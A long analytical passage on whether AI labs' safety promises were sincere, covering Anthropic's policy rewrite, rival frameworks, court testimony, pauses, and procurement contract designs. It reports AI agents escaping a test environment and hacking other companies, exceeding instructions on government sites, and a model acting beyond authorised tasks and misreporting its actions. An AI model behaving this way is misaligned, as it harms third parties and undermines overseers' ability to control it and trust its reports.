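A strict safety promise can make a company's risk assessments less honest, because tests rarely settle whether a model has crossed the line that triggers the promised response. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to show that the risk is low, but a pass doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.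 Someone at the company then has to judge whether the model has crossed the line, and the more drastic the promised response, the more reason they have to decide that it hasn't.

The incentive did not always prevail. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether they were needed, as with ASL-3 in 2025. But it also says ASL-3 was manageable to implement, so that decision doesn't show what it would have done if caution had required a long pause.

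On 10 November 2026, less than nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic declared that it had met its remaining threshold for automated research, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. Under version 3.4 of its policy, meeting the threshold mainly commits Anthropic to goals it was already pursuing and to outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, so the declaration required far less of it than it would have under version 2.2.

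Anthropic may also have made the declaration because AI research had sped up, or because the statement appeared in a share prospectus, where US law penalises companies for misleading investors. The August risk report had put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unredacted version that it was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The estimate was so close to the threshold that a small change in method could determine whether the models were judged to have crossed it.

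Version 3.0 also creates a new incentive of the same kind, to avoid concluding that Anthropic is far ahead, because the company must delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Rivals keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic can easily remain unsure.

Soon afterwards, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is narrower than the pause it promised in 2023, which also covered building larger models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But the decision shows that a lab may hold back a product without having promised to. A month earlier, Mowshowitz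 (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the company's prospectus that it would do little to slow down unless the whole industry did. In the spring, he had also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at a significant cost.

### Who had relied on the promise

The most specific complaint came from Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic. He said that the company's employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment, and that some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

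When someone complained that the original policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied publicly that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently had not read it. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had only meant that the policy stated the conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing because the exchange was about whether Anthropic would really pause.

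Another critic, commenting on Karnofsky's post, wrote that many people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised by how few people could say who had promised what and who had changed their plans as a result. His objection is fair, since the published complaints contain many more accounts of what employees said than of people taking jobs because of it.

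Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has since written that "many" of the thousands of people the company has recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says that these rivals almost always become more interested in it. He doesn't say that the promise to pause when things got dangerous was one of these practices, but if responsible practices attract recruits as strongly as he says, such a well-known promise probably attracted some too.

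People outside the labs had also put work into if-then commitments. Mowshowitz argues that much of the case for organisations such as METR was that their tests would show when a lab had to act on its commitments. METR staff replied in the same discussion that their main aim had always been to help the world understand the risks, which doesn't depend on any lab's promise. The labs' changes affected legislators less, because they had used the frameworks as a model for laws that require companies to publish a framework, and those laws remain in force.

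### What Anthropic kept, and GovAI's verdict

Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards in version 3.0. It promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections, including the filters that block help with biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. Williams and Freund point out that this promise is firmer than the one it replaced, because the old escape clause applied to everything.

The company also took on new duties. Every three to six months it must publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including risky ones that it uses only internally, and explain why it went ahead with them. If its case for continuing depends heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The company must also make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that works better and costs about the same. Since April, the trust has also been able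 to demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewer.

Anthropic has already loosened one of these duties slightly. In version 3.0, it promised to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. In version 3.4, it promises to show them to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a lightly redacted version. At the same time, it began disclosing where it has redacted the public version.

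Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive on a closer reading. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They considered the transparency measures valuable, although Anthropic still largely sets and grades its own goals. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for safety work.

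Their point about honesty is a persuasive defence of the rewrite, but it doesn't excuse the original promise. Habryka likewise thinks Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy but should still answer for having published it.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival.

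This exit is narrower than the one in Anthropic's version 2.0, because OpenAI has to wait until a rival releases a system, while Anthropic's exit applied as soon as a rival was about to cross a threshold. But the condition about overall risk is easiest to satisfy when risk is already high, since a second dangerous system may add little to the total once one is on the market. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival can also allow a large reduction in safeguards. If a rival's safeguards rated 40 out of 100 and OpenAI's rated 80, OpenAI could drop to 41 and still meet it.

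Google DeepMind made a similar change in February 2025. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, it wrote that if safeguards weren't ready in time, it would pause development or deployment or take other steps, such as more precise tests. In the second version, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole field and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other organisations did. It thus separated recommendations from firm promises a year before Anthropic did. In the third version, published in September 2025, it added some protections, including safety reviews before it used certain powerful models widely inside the company.

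Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, already included an exception for risks that rivals' models posed too. Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce, but it defined a critical risk as one where the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model already offered the same help, the promise would not apply. By July 2026, the AI Safety Index counted Meta among the four companies that had weakened or dropped a pledge to pause.

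Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their promises. The order of events suggests that companies had already done this with an earlier change. Anthropic widened its escape clause in October 2024, and within six months the other three had published clauses that made their safeguards depend on what other developers did. They may have reached the same conclusion independently, since they faced the same competition. But if Anthropic's first policy encouraged rivals to write their own, as the company says, its escape clause may have influenced them just as much.

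### How far this resembles renegotiation

Anthropic needed only the approval of its board, which had to consult the trust, to change its commitment, whereas a contractor would need the buyer's consent. It offered new reports and public goals in place of the pause, but the people who had relied on the pause had no say in whether this was a fair exchange.

European rules require a new tender when a contract's new terms might have let a different bidder win. By that test, Anthropic's move to version 3.0 of its framework was a substantial change. Anthropic published its original framework about three months before OpenAI published its own, and during that time it was the only lab with a detailed public promise to pause. If it had offered only version 3.0's terms in 2023, some researchers and supporters who were comparing labs might well have chosen differently.

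The rewrite was also foreseeable. Anthropic now says it knew from the start that it probably could not provide some of the later safeguards alone, and hoped governments would be ready to help by then. Karnofsky had recommended escape clauses for such policies before the rewrite. Several outsiders predicted that competition would weaken the promises.

Anthropic changed its promise instead of invoking the escape clause, which would have obliged it to acknowledge the overall risk and lobby for regulation. It said in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, had "not yet arisen". To its credit, Anthropic announced the change before the promise forced it to stop. But people who had accepted the escape clause lost the protection of its requirement that a rival move first.

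Competition from rivals is a weak explanation for the change. Anthropic was already behind OpenAI when it made the promise in 2023, and by 2026 it was arguably in the lead. Changed politics explain more, since the Trump administration was much less interested in regulating AI than the Biden administration had been. But a policy meant to last through several generations of models had to survive an election, and the risk that governments would not act was obvious. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said "we misjudged" the political environment, but one of Karnofsky's critics wrote that political support for slowing AI down was about what they had expected in 2023.

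This looks more like sincere optimism about governments than a plan to deceive, though the optimism was convenient. It let Anthropic promise a pause while expecting regulation to make pausing alone unnecessary. The stronger assurances employees gave in private are harder to judge. Some employees may have believed the company would stop regardless of what its rivals did, while colleagues who knew the policy's limits let them, and the people they were recruiting, keep believing it.

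## Insiders' accounts, court records and costly decisions as evidence of intent

Telling delusion from deception requires evidence of what the people who made a promise privately expected at the time. The best evidence would be a forecast, an email or a diary entry that predates the announcement. Sworn testimony from someone who took part in the decision comes next, then accounts by named former employees, and then anonymous reports. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, partly because Elon Musk sued it, so the smaller amount of evidence about other labs doesn't show that they were more honest.

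### Testimony in Musk's lawsuit

Musk co-founded OpenAI and now controls a rival, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying the company's nonprofit mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The trial in Oakland, California, produced 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses (Local News Matters, *The jury leaves us hanging*). On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), so no court has decided which witnesses were right.

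The most damaging testimony about safety came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who said under oath that Sam Altman had misled her about a new model (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). He had told her that OpenAI's legal department saw no need for a review by the deployment safety board, which examined models before release. *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that she then checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, whose account differed from Altman's. The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

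Murati's account is first-hand, and she checked the claim with the person best placed to know. She now runs a competing lab, but she complained to OpenAI's board about Altman's management in 2023, before she had a rival business to promote. Altman and Kwon may still have misunderstood each other. Altman also made the statement about one model and to a colleague. If Murati is right, he misrepresented a safety requirement inside the company, but this doesn't show that he doubted a public safety promise when OpenAI made it.

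Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher, testified that OpenAI had shifted from research towards products and that its safety teams had slowly eroded. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that OpenAI's lawyers got her to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", its approach to safety was better than xAI's. According to the article, one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's board to fire Altman in 2023 was Microsoft's deployment of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had approved it. Both accounts show that safety work or procedures later fell short, but not what OpenAI's leaders expected when they set them up.

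Murati had taken part in decisions about the Superalignment team's chips, and another witness, Ilya Sutskever, had co-led the team. They could probably have said whether OpenAI's leaders ever expected to deliver the promised 20% of computing power. But according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, much of the testimony was about whether Altman and Musk were trustworthy and how they managed people. Musk's case depended on the company's corporate structure, so his lawyers had little reason to ask about computing budgets.

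Twelve former employees filed a brief in the case in April 2025. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that they argued a planned restructuring would encourage OpenAI to cut more corners on safety. One of them, Todor Markov, said in a declaration that he had come to see OpenAI's charter as a smokescreen for attracting and keeping idealistic staff. This directly alleges deception, but Markov inferred the motive, largely from Altman's handling of the agreements that restricted departing employees, and he was working at Anthropic when he made the declaration.

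The case also made public one private record of the most useful kind, although it isn't about safety. In 2017 Brockman wrote in his journal that he did not want to say the founders were committed to keeping OpenAI a nonprofit, because that would prove to be a lie if they turned it into a company three months later. OpenAI said that Musk's side had quoted the journal out of context. Brockman may have been planning to mislead or trying to avoid it, but the entry records doubt about a commitment at the time. Nobody has published anything similar about a lab's safety promises.

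### Resignations and employee letters

Some employees give up a lot of money when they resign, which makes it more likely that they are sincere. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not take back such equity. His refusal is strong evidence that he had lost confidence in OpenAI, but it is only indirect evidence of what Altman believed.

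That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies know much more than the public about the risks of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They asked for protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to raise concerns. The letter is reasonable evidence that labs could mislead outsiders without being caught, but it gives no example of a promise that a lab's leaders privately doubted.

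Later resignations are similarly limited as evidence. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic within days of each other in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He resigned about two weeks before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but did not name any promise the company had broken. Zoë Hitzig had a different complaint: she left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Jan Leike's account of his time at OpenAI is more specific, but it describes how the company treated his team after the pledge.

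The case of Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who left OpenAI, is closer to that of the planners who faced pressure to change their forecasts. He wrote in an internal parting message that his team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Bonifield (2025), relaying a report by Wired, says OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on the economic downsides of AI. If so, the company's published research may have been more optimistic than its staff's private views. The evidence comes from anonymous sources and concerns jobs and the economy, so it is weak evidence about safety forecasts.

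*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, is unusual because leaders signed it alongside their staff. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down automated AI development. As Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so signing required little sacrifice.

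The signatories wrote that every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. This affects how to read their future promises, though it can't show what any of them believed in 2023. If a lab whose leader signed the letter now promises to pause on its own and later says competition made this impossible, it can hardly claim that the pressure was a surprise.

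### Reports of shortened testing

Testing schedules can show what managers expected before they knew the results. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

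OpenAI had promised the White House to test its models before release, and a week of tests technically kept that promise. The launch party is more revealing because it suggests that the company expected to launch on time whatever the testers found. However, OpenAI may simply have been confident that the model would pass. That confidence could have been reasonable, since GPT-4o was not a large step up in dangerous capabilities. Showing bad faith would require evidence that managers would have launched the model even if it had failed.

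In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Competitive pressure would explain the shorter testing well, but OpenAI hadn't promised a minimum number of days. The reports show that testing became much faster and possibly less thorough than outsiders might have assumed, but not that OpenAI had planned this when it promised to test.

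### When a costly decision is evidence

People can also reveal what they believe by giving something up. A costly signal is an action that requires giving up so much that a party without the claimed quality or intention would not take it. Suppose a pause would cost a lab 40 in lost business and bring it goodwill worth 30. A lab that cares only about its business won't pause, but one that also values the reduction in risk at 20 will, because it gains 50 and loses 40. Outsiders who see a pause can conclude that the lab cares about safety.

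The inference works only if the cost lies between 30 and 50. If a scandal raises the goodwill from a pause to 45, or the model is so faulty that withholding it costs only 25, both labs will pause, and outsiders can't tell from the pause which kind of lab it is. If the cost is above 50, neither lab pauses, so carrying on doesn't prove that a lab is indifferent. Outsiders don't know any of these amounts, but they can look for events that lowered the cost of a decision or raised its reward.

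| Decision | What the developer gave up | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic activates ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Computing power and engineering time | An earlier promise; liability for misuse |
| OpenAI pauses some training, announced August 2026 | Two weeks of training on models meant for release, and a longer delay to its largest planned run | A hacking incident; an earlier promise; pressure from staff and politicians |
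| OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | About 11 days | Incidents involving government websites |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A release planned for October | Faults that would have harmed customers |

### Anthropic's stricter safeguards

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4, although it was unsure whether the model needed them. The safeguards include filters that block help with weapons. These filters use computing power on every conversation they check, and an earlier version added 23.7% to the cost of running a model in Anthropic's published tests. No major incident had forced Anthropic to act, so public pressure is a weaker explanation for this decision than for OpenAI's decisions in 2026.

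Fear of liability could still explain much of the decision, since a company whose model helped someone make a biological weapon would face enormous lawsuits. Anthropic had also promised these safeguards in its framework, and eight days earlier it had relaxed the part on insiders, which made the promise easier to keep. The decision is moderate evidence that Anthropic meant to keep its ASL-3 promise.

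### OpenAI's August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. If he meant this, he had been less worried before, which fits sincere over-optimism about the company's safeguards. But an executive would also say this to make an earlier lack of care look like an honest mistake.

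OpenAI gave more details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning (a late stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It said new security work had caused "great cost and delays", but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

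OpenAI's pause was partly due to an existing promise. Its *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reached the highest danger level, Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its upcoming Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. If the two-week pause was over by 18 August, it had started before that decision, so the promise can't have been the only reason for it.

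Some critics thought OpenAI should have acted on the promise sooner. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that a model which had broken out and attacked another company should count as Critical. OpenAI had been treating GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time, as High, one level lower. But it tightened its controls on Astra before it was sure that the model was Critical. This is some evidence that OpenAI meant its 2025 promise, even if it was slow to decide when the promise applied.

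Legal exposure is a strong rival explanation. A company whose software has just broken into other companies' systems would want to stop it happening again, whether or not it cared about wider risks. By 10 August, US lawmakers were also stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the news report *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). OpenAI had to consider its researchers too, and its chief scientist had just signed *Pacing the Frontier*. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but also pointed to how OpenAI's researchers would have reacted without one.

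OpenAI was also preparing a share offering, which could be one of the largest in history, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Another hacking incident could have frightened investors, but so could a long delay, so the offering could have been a reason for or against pausing. The pause didn't keep Astra off the market for long. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model was Critical and described the safeguards for its release, which followed within weeks.

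### The September pause

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. Hours later, it announced that it had paused training of its latest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The timing makes the pause look like damage control.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the start of the pause to 20 September, after a research model had gained limited internet access. If that date is right, OpenAI paused five days before the public knew about the pause or the incidents. An unannounced pause earns no goodwill, so it is better evidence of real concern, although OpenAI may have expected the incidents to become public soon. On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that the company would slow down (Stanciuc,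 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). By OpenAI's dates, it had already begun to do so.

The political pressure was mixed. President Trump said that the US would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI had little reason to fear an immediate federal crackdown. But the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had written on 4 September, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), that labs should immediately agree on a way to pace development together. These lawmakers were harder to ignore because they had already shown they could pass laws.

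### The shelved model

Three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" and that it would not release the model as planned. The model was due to power ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the limits of an authorised task and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

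These safety problems are also product faults. A customer who lets an agent use their email and files would not want it to act without permission and then lie about it. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that nobody would debate whether a carmaker should release a car whose brakes sometimes fail. A company indifferent to safety might therefore have made the same decision. If a careful lab would shelve such a model nine times in ten and a careless one six times in ten, someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should raise the probability that OpenAI is careful from 50% to only 60%.

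OpenAI also lost less by shelving the model than it might have, because it still had new products to sell. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But OpenAI did give up something of value, since GPT-6.1 was also more persistent at completing tasks, which many customers would have paid for. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump, though OpenAI may not have chosen the date, since *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that The Wall Street Journal had the story first.

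Together, the 2026 decisions are reasonable evidence that OpenAI will give up some time and money for safety after an incident or a bad test result. They are much weaker evidence that its earlier promises were sincere. Its leaders could have made the Superalignment pledge cynically in 2023 and become frightened in 2026, or they could have meant it and gradually given the promised chips to other teams.

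### Records that would settle it

No public record shows that a lab's leaders privately expected to break a particular safety promise when they announced it. Nor has anyone at a lab been as frank as the British planner who said that planners often know the real costs. The closest thing to documented doubt is Anthropic's admission that it knew from the start that it probably could not provide some of its later safeguards alone. This did not contradict its promise to pause, since the promise was to pause if safeguards were lacking. But it made it more likely that the promise would require a pause, and readers of the promise would have wanted to know that.

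The most useful records for judging the Superalignment pledge would be OpenAI's computing budgets from the summer of 2023 and the drafts of its announcement. If managers had already planned to give alignment research 2%, the pledge was deceptive. If they had planned for 20% and cut it later, a change in circumstances or priorities would be a better explanation. If nobody had drawn up a budget, the company probably made the pledge without working out how to keep it, which is careless rather than deceptive.

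For Anthropic, the equivalent evidence would be internal estimates from 2023 of how likely the company was to need a pause and whether it would go through with one. For shortened testing, it would be any discussion of what would happen to the launch date if a model failed its tests. In both cases, the most reliable estimates would come from staff who did not have to promote the promise.

Labs may create better records from now on. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI's staff included dated forecasts of what they expected to go wrong, and the company kept the original versions, investigators could later compare them with its public statements from the time.

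## Contract terms that penalise lowballing or reward accurate forecasts

Public buyers rarely see a bidder's private estimates, so they have developed rules that don't require proof of what the bidder believed. The table lists the main ones.

| Design | Works best against | Weak against | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance bond | Deception, and bids from firms with little to lose | Delusion, unless the guarantor checks the estimate | Fewer bidders |
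| Questions about very low offers | Honest mistakes, including those that selection picks out | Deception by a bidder with an answer ready | Delay and disputes |
| Average-bid auction | Selection | Delusion that all bidders share | Higher prices and collusion |
| Past-performance scoring | Deception, and delusion that feedback can correct | One-off projects | A disadvantage for newcomers |
| Bids on time, with daily penalties | Deception about dates | Delusion | Higher prices |
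| Menu of contracts | Deception | Delusion | Complexity |
| Reference class forecasting | Delusion, and deception if an outsider makes the forecast | Selection among similar projects | Looser budgets |

### Performance bonds

A performance bond is money or a third-party guarantee that is forfeited if the contractor does not deliver. Take again the tunnel that costs 100, and a firm that expects, with probability q, to extract an extra payment r once work has begun. Suppose the firm forfeits a sum F whenever it does so. Its break-even bid b then satisfies b + q(r − F) = 100, or

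b = 100 − q(r − F).

With r at 30 and q at 0.8, the firm can bid 76 without a bond, 84 if F is 10 and 92 if F is 20. When F equals r, the bracket is zero and the firm has to bid 100, the true cost. To set F, the buyer needs to know how much a contractor could extract, but not how likely it is to succeed. If F is larger than r, a firm that has a choice will stop asking for extras, but a firm that might need more money through no fault of its own will add the risk to its price, and bid 108 when F is 40.

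The formula assumes that the buyer always collects. If it collects only half the time, F must be 60 to have the same effect. *Court Efficiency and Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Moretti and colleagues, 2013) found that Italian public works finished later where the courts were inefficient. It explains this with a model in which buyers avoid litigation by not enforcing penalties for late delivery, so contractors take longer.

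An ordinary bond also covers less than F. It pays out only when the contractor fails to finish on the agreed terms, so a buyer who has agreed to a higher price has nothing to claim. A contract could say that the contractor forfeits the bond by asking for more money, but this would punish contractors who have a good reason to ask, such as a fault in the buyer's design.

Limited liability is another difficulty, because a firm with assets of 10 cannot forfeit 30. Buyers therefore ask for a guarantee from a surety company, which must help finish the job or pay a fixed sum if the contractor fails. Calveras and colleagues show how this guarantee changes the bids of firms close to bankruptcy. For the job that costs either 70 or 130, with equal probability, a firm with no assets could bid 70. If the buyer demands a bond of 60, the surety examines the firm's accounts and charges a fee of 30 (ignoring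 interest), because it expects to pay out 60 half the time. The firm then has to bid 100 to cover the fee and the lower cost of 70. A rich firm would also bid 100, so the poor one loses its advantage.

In this example, a bond of 60 is enough for a contract worth 100. Calveras and colleagues found that the best size for a bond depends on how uncertain the cost is, not on its expected size. They therefore criticised the American practice of requiring bonds for the full contract price. A local road, which builders have made many times, needs a smaller bond relative to its price than a project like the Channel Tunnel.

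They also warn against using a bank's letter of credit instead. The bank makes the contractor pledge assets worth the full amount, so it takes no risk and has no reason to check whether the contractor can do the job. The pledge also weakens the contractor. A firm with assets of 40 could survive a loss of 30, but not after pledging 30 to the bank.

The field evidence favours bonds, though the effects are modest. Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2022), in *Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement*, studied US government contracts from 2005 to 2015, using a change in the contract size at which construction work required a bond. Bonds reduced delays by 10.5% and extra costs by 3.7%. After premiums, the savings were about 4% of the federal construction budget. They also found suggestive evidence that sureties helped by both screening and monitoring contractors.

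A deluded contractor will readily accept a bond because it doesn't expect to forfeit the money. The surety protects against delusion better than the threat of forfeiture does, because it makes its own assessment and loses money if it shares the contractor's optimism. But the surety assesses only the contractor, so the bond doesn't help if a city has understated the cost of a railway to win a grant.

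Bonds can also keep firms from bidding. ENR's *Bonds on Big Projects Often Fall Short of Full Contract Value* reports that bond requirements on very large American projects have priced out potential bidders. Some states have responded by cutting the required cover to as little as a quarter of the project's cost, but this can backfire, as it did on Indiana's I-69 highway. According to *Playing It Safe or Playing Favorites*, an American law review article, many people believe that bonds unnecessarily exclude businesses owned by women and minorities.

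Drake and Xu (2025), in *Contractual Requirements and Bidding Behavior in Public Procurement With Entry*, confirm that higher entry costs reduce competition. Having fewer bidders hurts the buyer if the firms that stayed out could have built for less, but it also shrinks the selection effect. In the tunnel example with honest estimates, going from five bidders to two halves the expected overrun, from 13.3 to 6.7.

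### Rejecting offers that look too low

The EU's 2014 procurement directive requires buyers to ask for an explanation when an offer looks abnormally low (Article 69, *Abnormally low tenders*). The bidder can point to a cheaper method, unusually good terms from suppliers or an original design. The buyer may reject the offer only if the evidence does not account for the price, but must reject it if the price is low because the firm breaks environmental, social or labour law. The EU's Court of Justice has confirmed that buyers must identify and investigate such offers (Geldards, *ECJ hands down judgment on abnormally low tenders*).

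This procedure is good for finding mistakes. A firm that forgot to include ventilation may notice the omission while explaining its price, so the procedure helps against delusion and against the selection of bids that erred low. It is weaker against deception, because a firm that plans to recover its losses through extras can attribute its low price to efficient methods. The article sets no numerical threshold for an abnormally low price, so much depends on the buyer's judgement.

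The EU may soon change these rules. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*, a proposed law would make the best ratio of price to quality the standard for awarding contracts. Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026) lists abnormally low tenders among the subjects the draft affects. If price counts for less, firms will have less reason to understate it and more reason to exaggerate quality, which is harder to measure.

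An automatic limit on low bids avoids the need for judgement. In 2003, Calveras and colleagues named Belgium, Greece, Italy and Spain as countries that excluded offers too far below the average or the second-lowest bid. In Italy, firms offered discounts on a maximum price, and the buyer set aside the highest and lowest tenth of the discounts and averaged the rest. The buyer then averaged the discounts above that figure and gave the contract to the firm with the largest discount below this second average.

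The winner of such an auction is no longer the firm that made the largest error, so most of the selection effect disappears. But firms have little reason to bid what the work would cost them, since they win by guessing what the others will bid. If they all offer the same discount, the buyer has to choose at random.

Firms that collude can also move the average. Suppose a buyer rejects every bid more than 10% below the average. An honest firm bids 100, and three members of a cartel bid 118, 120 and 122. The average is 115, so the buyer rejects the honest bid for being below 103.5, and the cartel wins at 118. This happened in Turin, where a court convicted members of several cartels. Conley and Decarolis (2016) used the case in *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions* to develop tests for such groups.

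*Awarding Price, Contract Performance, and Bids Screening* (Decarolis, 2014) examines Italian buyers that replaced average-bid auctions with ordinary lowest-price ones. Winning prices fell, but delays and cost overruns increased. Checking whether low bids were credible reduced these problems, which supports the EU's approach of questioning low bids rather than automatically excluding them.

A buyer can also weaken selection openly, by drawing lots. *Can Lotteries Improve Procurement Outcomes?* (Estache, Foucart and Serebrisky, 2025) argues that adding a lottery to an auction can reduce the risks from limited liability, renegotiation and bid-rigging, but calls the evidence modest. In the tunnel example, drawing at random from the three lowest of five honest bids would also halve the expected overrun. But when some firms really are cheaper, a lottery will often pass them over.

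### Scoring past performance

If a buyer considers past performance when awarding contracts, a contractor's future business acts as a bond. In the formula above, a bad score that costs a firm 30 in later profits has the same effect as an F of 30, but nobody has to deposit money or go to court.

*Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016) studies a large Italian utility company that inspected its contractors' work against more than a hundred quality and safety requirements. The company then announced that their scores would count, alongside price, when it awarded future contracts. Compliance rose from about 25% of the requirements to more than 80%, while winning prices did not rise significantly overall.

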